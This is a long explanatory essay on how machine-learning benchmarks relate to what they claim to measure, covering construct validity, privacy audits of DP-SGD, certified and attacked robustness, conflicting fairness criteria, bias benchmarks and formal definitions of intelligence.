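When a benchmark's items are chosen for convenience, its score may support a narrower claim than it appears to. The AIME mathematics competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score wouldn't predict performance on larger numbers. They consider GSM8K a generally valid benchmark for school mathematics problems, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as measuring logical reasoning.

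The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions given in the papers to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely agreed definition. To settle a dispute about what "harmlessness" or "reasoning" means, researchers need an account of how such words get their meaning, which better sampling can't provide.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists have faced this problem since at least the 1950s, because they also measure things nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws or regularities that connect the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. On this view, a psychologist explains what anxiety is by saying how it relates to other things.

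In their invented example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but almost none with career aims. This pattern fits anxiety better than ambition, though none of the correlations defines anxiety.

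A single criterion often isn't enough, as the history of one personality scale shows. Psychologists developed the scale to identify hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among professional actors, high school dropouts and hunters who had carelessly shot someone. No simple description of behaviour covers all these groups. But Cronbach and Meehl report that clinicians familiar with the scale could readily have guessed these results, because they had a rough theory of the trait behind it.

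In the argument-based view of Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score rather than to the test itself. A mathematics score could be valid evidence that a model can solve school problems but poor evidence that it can do a company's accounts. The four-step procedure applied to ImageNet follows this view.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offered a simpler and stricter account. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For a reasoning benchmark to be valid in this sense, reasoning must be a real attribute that some models have more of than others, and having more of it must raise their scores. A correlation with other tests wouldn't establish this.

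Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He objects that the causal account leaves unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrower things, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. The causal account may therefore suit the claim that a model can add long before it suits the claim that a model can reason.

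Freiesleben objects that the argument-based view explains how to defend a claim about reasoning but gives little help in deciding what reasoning is. Kane himself thought that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network, and Freiesleben notes proposals to treat the three accounts as complementary. So the choice is less stark than his title suggests. A network can define "reasoning", an argument can justify a particular use of a reasoning score, and causal evidence can strengthen both where researchers can get it.

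Borsboom and his co-authors doubted that networks could do even this much, because few psychological terms have a unique place in a network. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have been short of data, since they can't easily give the same people dozens of tests. Running many benchmarks on the same models is much easier.

### Designing a reasoning benchmark

Freiesleben recommends starting with the network and then designing the benchmarks. For reasoning, he uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities are related. Its top level is a general factor called g, which many psychologists interpret as general intelligence. The middle level contains broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, which Freiesleben treats as tasks. The reasoning tasks include continuing a sequence,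 judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises and planning several steps ahead.

His procedure has four steps:

1. **Define the network.** Researchers list the tasks that make up reasoning, give each a weight, and state how reasoning should relate to other capabilities. In his example, it should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
2. **Build a benchmark for each task.** The items should represent the task, and two independently built benchmarks for it should give similar results. If people will use the score to predict something, such as how well a model fills in tax forms, researchers should check that it does.
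3. **Combine the scores and check the relationships.** A model's reasoning score is the weighted average of its task scores. Researchers calculate it for many models and see whether it correlates with the other capabilities as the network predicts.
4. **Resolve any conflicts.** If the predictions fail, researchers change the benchmarks or the network and try again. If they succeed, the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network.

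The weights in the first step need to be justified. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular collection of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average over questions therefore gives law almost six times as much weight as chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is the better sign of general intelligence.

The third step is difficult because a correlation between two benchmarks may have a cause that has nothing to do with the network. Sühr and colleagues suggest that many benchmarks might partly measure the amount of computation used in training. If a reasoning benchmark and an emotional-intelligence benchmark each have a correlation of 0.9 with training computation and are otherwise unrelated, they will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. Testing more models won't remove this correlation. Researchers would have to compare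 models trained with similar amounts of computation, or control for it in some other way.

They also have to decide which models to include. The Open LLM Leaderboard listed about 4,500 models when Sühr and colleagues examined it, but many were variants of a few original models. Counting each variant separately would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### When the theory and the scores disagree

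If the correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence were 0.81, the network's prediction would have failed. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations: the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor way to check the prediction. The result alone doesn't show which is right, a difficulty philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem.

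Freiesleben thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for validating them are still immature. He mentions studies suggesting that language models may do very well on reasoning but badly on working memory. A few such models wouldn't refute the theory, since a positive correlation between the two across many models allows for exceptions. But if the pattern were widespread, researchers would have to ask whether the memory tests are faulty or whether reasoning in these models doesn't depend on working memory the way it does in people.

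Always blaming the benchmarks would be a mistake, because researchers could keep adjusting them until the scores matched the human theory, and the match would then be no evidence for it. Cronbach and Meehl recommend choosing what to revise according to how much independent support the test and the theory each have. After either is revised, they want new data before anyone relies on the result. They also accept that a test can become more trusted than the standard first used to validate it. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because it agreed with teachers' judgements, but later trusted it even when several teachers disagreed with a score.

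### Do human theories fit models?

Sühr and colleagues argue that a psychological test's scores may mean something different outside the population it was calibrated for, such as English-speaking adults. They add that the trait the test measures may not exist in language models, or may take another form.

Psychologists can check part of this with a model of how a trait produces answers:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ · ξ + εᵢ

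Xᵢ is the response to item i, ξ is the person's level of the trait, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the trait affects the response. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of responses whichever group they belong to. Leaked answers could break this condition, because a model that had memorised an item would do better on it than an equally able model that hadn't.

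Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. One item is about whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things, and the answer should reflect open-mindedness. In a human sample, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in responses. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

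Average scores can hide such differences. Many questionnaires include reversed items, for which agreement counts against the trait. If half the items are reversed, a model that always answers "agree a little" gets 4 on half of them and 2 on the other half. Its average of 3 is close to typical human averages, even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than it appears. The human sample was 470 different people, whereas the 100 sets of GPT-4 answers came from one model and differed only because of randomness in text generation. GPT-4's answers didn't vary at all on 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those items out. The result shows that differences between one model's runs don't follow the human pattern, but not whether differences between models do, which is what matters for comparing their capabilities. Sühr and colleagues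 acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable.

Sühr and colleagues would prefer researchers to develop new constructs for the ways models actually differ. Freiesleben starts from human theory because readers will interpret "reasoning" as they would if the word described a person. The two positions overlap. Sühr and colleagues also say that anyone who claims to measure a trait with a clear human counterpart should show that the scores fit the network of relations found in humans, and Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may turn out to be different. Researchers who keep a human word therefore have to show that its usual implications hold, while those who coin a new term can start with a smaller claim.

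### How a benchmark can change the capability

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that benchmarks can change what researchers mean by a capability. Researchers first assume that a good benchmark score indicates a broader capability. They then design models to score well, and gradually come to understand the capability as whatever the benchmark can detect. Features that the benchmark can't detect drop out of the concept, so nobody notices that the models lack them.

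In Kalaitzidis's account, the target that a measure is meant to track shifts towards the measure itself. This problem is different from contamination. It also goes beyond Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it, because that law assumes the target stays fixed when the measure stops tracking it.

Kalaitzidis proposes a four-step audit to prevent this. Researchers state the capability they are claiming, identify the theory behind it, work out what that theory requires of a system and its surroundings, and check whether the benchmark can distinguish a system that meets these requirements from one that imitates it. The worked example is a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously. The proposal appeals to cybernetics, which explains learning as the correction of errors through continuous feedback from the environment.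 But its tests measure how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's level of language. A system might do well on the first test because of its earlier training, without any such feedback. Kalaitzidis suggests interrupting the feedback during the test, since a system that depends on it should then adapt less well.

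This is a good criticism of the proposed tests, but it doesn't establish the larger historical claim. The tests are only proposals, so they can't yet have changed what researchers mean by autonomous learning. SQuAD is a better example, because it may have led researchers to think of question answering as reading comprehension. The audit's standard is also very demanding. A benchmark fails if any system without the required mechanism can pass it, and Block's machine of stored conversations could pass any test based only on its replies. In practice, researchers can rule out only the rival mechanisms they have thought of. Kalaitzidis does say that the method should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well.

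Under a strict benchmark definition there would be no trap, because there was never a separate capability to lose sight of.

### Is a network of benchmarks a third kind of definition?

Whether a network offers a new kind of definition depends on what researchers include in it. If "reasoning" only names the weighted average of several task scores, it is still defined by a benchmark, though a larger one. Sühr and colleagues call this type of measurement model formative, because the scores make up the property. In a reflective model, the property produces the scores, as a room's temperature produces the readings on several thermometers.

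Cronbach and Meehl similarly distinguish listing tests whose scores rise and fall together from saying what those tests have in common. Only the second uses a construct, because it implies how people will do on tests nobody has tried.

A network that includes such predictions is best seen as a third kind of definition, a theoretical one, in which benchmarks serve as evidence. A benchmark score can then mismeasure the capability, which it could not do if the benchmark defined it. This would happen if a reasoning benchmark turned out to track mainly training computation. No one can prove that a model satisfies a theoretical definition, the way they could with a formal criterion, because the evidence consists of correlations that new data might overturn.

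Correlations across many models help researchers decide whether a benchmark should be called a test of "reasoning", but they don't establish whether a particular model can reason. To decide that, researchers still need a pass mark or some other rule, and a score close to the mark leaves the answer uncertain.

When a theory defines a concept, a new way of measuring it need not create a new concept. Cronbach and Meehl note that physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of the gas in a room in entirely different ways, but a well-supported theory connects the two measurements. A theory could connect two very different reasoning benchmarks in the same way.

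The drawback is that changing the theory changes what the word means. Suppose reasoning depends on working memory in one laboratory's theory but not in another's. The laboratories could agree on every score and still disagree about whether a benchmark measures reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl therefore ask researchers to state their theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it.

Schimmack finds in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists use networks as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Most machine-learning researchers also have no tested network for a term like "reasoning". They can still report a model's expected accuracy on a described kind of item, with its margin of error, which is more useful to many users than a claim about reasoning.

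## Privacy, robustness and fairness: properties with both kinds of definition

A reasoning benchmark is hard to check partly because nobody has an exact definition of reasoning to compare it with. Privacy, robustness and fairness have both exact definitions and tests. Comparing the definitions with the tests has worked well for privacy and robustness, but for fairness it has mainly exposed disagreement about what the word means.

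### Privacy: proofs and attacks

A model often fits its training data more closely than new data. If a hospital's model makes an unusually small error on someone's record, an attacker can guess that the person was a patient there. Researchers call this a membership inference attack.

Differential privacy limits how well any such attack can work. It is a property of the training procedure, which usually involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, give the standard definition. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and every set E of possible results,

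Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

For instance, E could be all the models that make an error below 0.1 on Ann's record. If ε and δ are both zero, training is equally likely to produce one of these models with or without her record in the data, so an attacker learns nothing about whether it was there. Larger values allow more leakage. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann's record goes in. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, nobody who sees the trained model can guess correctly more than about 73% of the time. Raising ε to 10 raises that limit to 99.995%.

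Most private training uses DP-SGD. At each step, the software computes how each record in a random batch would change the model, caps the size of each change, averages the changes and adds random noise. Researchers can then prove an upper bound on ε by adding up the possible leakage over all the steps. The true value may be lower, partly because the standard proof allows for an attacker who sees the model after every step, while many real attackers see only the final model.

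Auditors look for a lower bound by attacking the procedure themselves. They plant a distinctive record, called a canary, in the training data of some models and leave it out for others. Then they try to tell which models trained on it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of models with the canary that they identify correctly, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of models without it that they wrongly pick out. Rearranging the definition gives a formula that appears in *Canaries in the Bank* (2026):

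ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and δ is zero. Their ratio is 6, so ε must be at least ln 6, or about 1.8. The audit would refute a claim that ε is 1, because an ε of 1 allows a true-positive rate of at most 13.6% when the false-positive rate is 5%.

The formula assumes that the auditors know the rates exactly, but they have to estimate them from a limited number of models, so a low audited value may mean only that the audit was small. If the 30% and 5% came from 200 models with the canary and 200 without, a cautious auditor would use the lower end of the likely range for the first rate (about 25%) and the upper end for the second (about 8%). The bound then drops from 1.8 to about 1.1. Even an attack that made no mistakes on the 400 models could establish only that ε is at least about 4.2. To establish a value of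 10 this way, auditors would have to train about 67,000 models without the canary, though 200 with it would still be enough.

### What privacy audits have found

Modi and colleagues compared the two bounds on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained 400 models for each audit, using DP-SGD with a proven ε of 10. They also tested a version with a filter that repeatedly drops the records with the most extreme influence on training, up to a tenth of the data in total. They proved that the filter leaves the guarantee unchanged, so the upper bound is 10 throughout the table.

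| Canary | Dataset | Audited ε, ordinary DP-SGD | Audited ε, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image altered to fool the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Training image with a wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Training image with a wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image that varies in an unusual direction | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
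| Image that varies in an unusual direction | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |

These are estimates, not strict lower bounds, because the researchers drew more information from 400 models by using statistical shortcuts that can overstate ε. Earlier auditors had used the same shortcuts.

Judged only by these audits, the filtered procedure is almost perfectly private. Modi and colleagues say that either the true ε is much smaller than the proof suggests or the audits have a blind spot. A blind spot is plausible because the filter removes unusual records and canaries are unusual by design. The researchers tried to design a canary that would evade the filter, but the filter caught it before training ended.

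Audited values also depend on how good the canaries are. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, a 2025 paper, reports audits of training with a proven ε of 8. Random canaries gave values of 0.12 to 0.15, while optimised ones gave 0.39. The higher value came from a better attack, since the training was no less private. Auditors allowed to manipulate the training steps directly have come much closer to the proven bound for DP-SGD, in some cases within 30% of it. The bound is therefore fairly tight against such a powerful attacker, though it may be loose against one who can only add a photograph to the data.

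A defence with no proof is in a weaker position. HAMP, for example, hides how confident a model is in its answers, which many membership attacks rely on. Later researchers attacked it using only the model's chosen labels, recording whether the model still classified each image correctly after small shifts and flips. When Modi and colleagues repeated this attack, the true-positive rate was 28.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. By the formula, ε is then at least about 5.7, before allowing for sampling error.

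Proven privacy guarantees also need empirical tests. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that a small software bug can silently void a guarantee. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) treats an audited lower bound above the claimed ε as evidence that the procedure violates its guarantee. Tests can also reveal differences that ε and δ don't capture. *How to DP-fy Your Data* reports that training runs with the same ε and δ but different settings, such as batch size, can leak significantly different amounts.

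### Robustness: changes too small to matter

An image classifier may recognise a cat but call it a dog after someone changes the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define a classifier f as robust at an input x, within a radius r, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r

Here d measures the distance between two inputs. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is to let every colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so it can have about 10^3,780 altered versions, far too many to test one by one.

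A classifier can be robust at an image but wrong, for example if it labels a cat as a dog and keeps that label after every small change to the image. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test images on which a classifier is both correct and robust. Calculating it exactly is usually impractical for large networks, because checking robustness is NP-complete for a common type of network. Researchers instead calculate upper and lower bounds.

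One way to prove robustness is to build a network whose scores can't change too quickly. A network gives each class a score and chooses the highest. Suppose that changing the input by a distance t moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L · t, where L is a known number called a Lipschitz constant. If the winning class leads by m, the answer can't change until the gap closes. The shortest way to close it is to lower the winner's score and raise the runner-up's by m/2 each, which moves the list by m/√2. The input must therefore change by at least

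m / (√2 · L)

With a lead of 1.4 and L = 1, no change to the input smaller than about 0.99 can alter the answer. The smallest change that does alter it may be much larger, because the network's scores may change more slowly than L allows.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network gets right and for which someone has proved robustness. It can't be higher than robust accuracy, but it can be lower if some true cases lack a proof. Testers get an upper bound by attacking the network, often with AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods that search for harmful changes. An image that survives may still have a harmful change that the search missed. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, summarise the relationship as

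certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The two bounds can be very close. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network to be easy to verify and tested it on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. A verifier proved robustness for 3,584 of them, and the network still classified 3,669 correctly under AutoAttack. That leaves 85 images undecided, so the network's robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%.

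The bounds can also leave a network's robustness almost unknown. Melis and colleagues' network learned partly from a "teacher" network that had trained on attacked images in the usual way. The teacher had an accuracy of 41.99% under attack, but the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the teacher might be more robust than its student or much less so. The teacher was more accurate on unaltered images, at 73.55% against 53.69%, so the student's guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy.

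The table compares these results with others for the same limit of 8 per colour value. The last two rows come from the public leaderboard RobustBench as of April 2026.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues' network | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Its teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0%, from ten images |
| SortNet, the best certified result in their comparison | 54.84% | Not given | 40.39% |
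| Top network on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% | Not given |
| Ordinary network on RobustBench | 94.78% | 0.0% | At most 0.0% |

The best accuracy under attack is 33 points above the best certified accuracy, so a buyer who insists on a proof currently has to give up that much. The two figures belong to different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how far off either bound is. Even without a proof, robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared networks trained to resist attacks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Under the same limit on CIFAR-10, the resistant networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on these images.

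### Defences that passed early tests

The history of robustness research gives good reason to distrust accuracy under attack. According to Brau and colleagues, researchers commonly show that a defence works against known attacks, and others then weaken it with stronger or better-tuned ones. Many attacks use the network's gradient, which indicates how changing each pixel would affect the scores. Some defences made the gradient useless, so attacks failed to find harmful changes that still existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found this effect in seven of nine defences from one leading conference and showed that attackers could get around it.

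RobustBench lists three published defences with an accuracy below 0.3% under attack, though all three networks classify at least 89% of unaltered images correctly. Scores near the top of the ranking still get corrected, by smaller amounts. The MeanSparse network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%, and it now ranks second. Bunzel uses the older figure and calls MeanSparse the most robust network.

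Researchers can say that MeanSparse's first score was too high because they use AutoAttack to estimate robust accuracy, not to define it.

### Fairness: two criteria that conflict

Fairness also has formal criteria, but some of them conflict. Courts in the United States use risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS to predict whether defendants will commit further offences. Suppose a tool flags defendants as likely to be rearrested. One criterion, equal error rates, requires the tool to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. Another, equal predictive value, requires that the same share of flagged defendants in each group are rearrested.

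Both sound reasonable. In this invented example, the tool has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, but police later rearrest a larger share of one group than of the other, so the groups have different base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rearrested people the tool flagged | 400 | 160 |
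| Other people the tool flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Predictive value | 400/500 = 80% | 160/320 = 50% |

The tool meets the first criterion but not the second. A flag is right 80% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B, so a judge who treats all flags alike will more often be wrong about flagged people in group B. To raise group B's predictive value to 80% while still flagging 160 of the people later rearrested, the tool could flag only 40 of the 800 who are not. Its false-positive rate in group B would then be 5%, and people who are not rearrested would be four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

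More training data won't necessarily remove the conflict. If b is a group's base rate and PPV is its predictive value,

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × (b / (1 − b))

In the example, TPR/FPR is 4 for both groups, while b/(1 − b) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The right-hand side is therefore 4 for group A and 1 for group B, so the predictive values are 80% and 50%. When two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their predictive values must differ unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

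The formula proves that the criteria conflict, but people still have to decide which matters more, and a dataset can't settle that question either. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that papers on fair algorithms commonly use risk-assessment data, particularly from COMPAS, as a benchmark. Such data can show how a tool's error rates differ between groups, but only relative to the recorded outcomes. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a tool with equal error rates for arrests may have unequal error rates for offences.

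### Bias benchmarks for language models

Benchmarks of bias in language models often measure neither criterion. Many compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, one with a stereotype and one without. Others test whether a model links "he" or "she" to an occupation more accurately when the pairing fits a stereotype.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) audited four such benchmarks using measurement modelling, the method that Subramonian and colleagues later applied to k-WL. The title refers to an item in the StereoSet benchmark that begins with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon, with "Norwegian" misspelt. The model then chooses between two continuations, in which an exchange student is a star of either the school's art and drama events or its football team. StereoSet labels this as a test of racial stereotypes, but it is unclear which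 stereotype it involves or which continuation a good model should prefer.

The researchers checked a sample of 100 items from each benchmark, or all 120 items in the smallest, for problems like these. In the last column, items count as acceptable if their only faults were basic, such as typing errors or mismatched sentence structure.

| Benchmark | No problems found | No problems, or only basic ones |
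|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choices within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choices between sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, pronouns that grammar can settle | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, pronouns that need general knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Careful proofreading would therefore fix few items. These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement, but the researchers checked whether each benchmark had any clear definition of stereotyping, not whether it met their own. They often found no clear definition.

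Some faults came from the design. StereoSet can compare "the mother was caring" with "the mother was mean", which changes the description but keeps the group. Blodgett and colleagues point out that such a pair can't test the more harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers. The scoring rule is also questionable, because StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs treat a model as unbiased if it prefers the stereotype half the time. A model could get this ideal score by always preferring the stereotypes about one religion and always rejecting those about another.

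Later work suggests that the problems weren't limited to these four benchmarks. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found unbalanced coverage and annotation flaws in many widely used datasets. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of ten tests of gender bias about occupations on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.

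Eight of the ten tests detected bias. On the other two, the models nearly always gave neutral answers such as "unknown". But the eight tests didn't agree on which models were more biased. Agreement between their rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and chance alone would give about 0.12. With so few tests and models, the study could have missed weak agreement, though probably not strong agreement.

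The tests might have disagreed because they measure different things, or because they are too noisy to rank similar models. To find out, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models that differed more in ability. Some tests became more consistent. One rose from 0.39 to 0.71 on a measure of whether two halves of the same test rank models alike. But agreement between tests still didn't rise above chance, which the researchers take as evidence that the tests measure different things. Several tests in this comparison remained very inconsistent, though, and noisy tests can't be expected to agree, so noise could still explain much of the result.

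The direction of the bias is better evidence. When models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they mostly favoured women. When they wrote freely or decided whom a pronoun referred to, they followed the usual male stereotypes. Noise alone wouldn't produce this pattern. A single bias score would not show that a model can both favour women in hiring decisions and assume that an engineer is a man. This matters to buyers who choose models by their scores on fairness benchmarks, a practice Guey and colleagues say is increasingly common.

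### When a proof and a test can check each other

In privacy and robustness research, proofs and attacks bound the same quantity from opposite sides, so each can expose mistakes in the other. If an attack changes a network's answer on an image that a verifier had certified as robust, either the verifier or the attack has an error. BREC used theory in the same way when a network appeared to separate more pairs of graphs than its design allowed. A wide gap between the bounds is also useful because it shows where researchers need a tighter proof or a stronger attack.

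No such inequality connects a StereoSet score with a hiring model's error rates. A language model could get the ideal 50% and still reject qualified women more often than qualified men. An auditor who cares about equal error rates can check for them directly on a sample of applicants, with a margin of error, but somebody who thinks fairness requires equal predictive value could accept the results and still call the model unfair.

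People can also dispute what "private" and "robust" mean. Differential privacy usually protects one record at a time. If a family's address appears in 20 records, a guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0 for each record allows an ε of up to 20 for all of them together. A network with a perfect certified score for colour changes of up to 8 may still fail when the whole picture moves one pixel to the left, since that can change many colour values by more than 8. The proofs and attacks still give information about the quantity that researchers defined, but a buyer has to decide whether that quantity covers the risk they are worried about. They may instead need a guarantee for a whole family's records or for shifted images.

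## Intelligence: what happens to a definition when its benchmark is passed

Unlike privacy and robustness, intelligence has no exact definition that many researchers accept, so researchers have proposed formulas, tests and combinations of the two. AI systems have now passed some tests that people once cited as evidence that machines lacked general intelligence, and supporters have had to decide what a pass means.

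### A formula covering every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a definition that was formal, objective and usable as a practical test. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they measure an agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions, such as a maze or a chess opponent. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

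K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2^−10, or 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. An agent therefore scores well by earning rewards in many different environments, especially simple ones. A program that plays chess well but can do nothing else gets a low score.

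Nobody can calculate this score exactly, mainly because of K. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those may run for a very long time before doing anything useful, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. So even when people find a short program, they usually can't prove that it is the shortest.

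*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable". A computer could produce estimates that approach the true value, but nobody would know how close the latest estimate was. The paper's practical version is a benchmark that uses a formal rule to generate random programs, runs an agent in them as environments and averages its rewards. Short programs come up more often than long ones, which roughly reproduces the formula's weights.

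K also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose one agent earns the full reward in environment A and nothing in B, while another does the opposite. If A takes 2 bits and B takes 10, these environments add 0.25 to the first agent's score and about 0.001 to the second's. In a language where A takes 10 bits and B takes 2, the second agent scores higher.

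Switching languages changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. A difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. A language with a built-in command for chess could make the chess program look highly intelligent. The definition is therefore objective only after somebody has chosen a language, and the formula doesn't determine that choice.

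Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is also open to dispute. They justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on making decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection matters because the weights favour agents that assume simple explanations, which may be a poor strategy for problems such as choosing medical treatments from incomplete data.

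### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, which it distinguishes from the skills themselves. If one system reaches a given standard at chess after 100 games and another needs 10 million, they have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent, provided it didn't start with more knowledge of chess.

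In simplified form, a system's efficiency on a task is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it gained from practice. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond that practice. The full definition averages over a chosen range of tasks. It uses the same theory of program length as Legg and Hutter's formula, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

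Chollet therefore also built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and geometry. Each has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

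The benchmark records how many puzzles a system solves, while the formula defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions the definition itself, accepting efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubting that the everyday notion reduces to it.

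### A battery of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI in ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 signifies AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
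|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories still gets 9 points for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could be generally intelligent.

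The weights affect how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not which systems count as AGI, because a total of 100 requires full marks in every domain. GPT-5's score of 57 makes it appear more than halfway to AGI. It would have scored zero overall if the domain scores had been multiplied instead of added, because it scored zero for storing memories.

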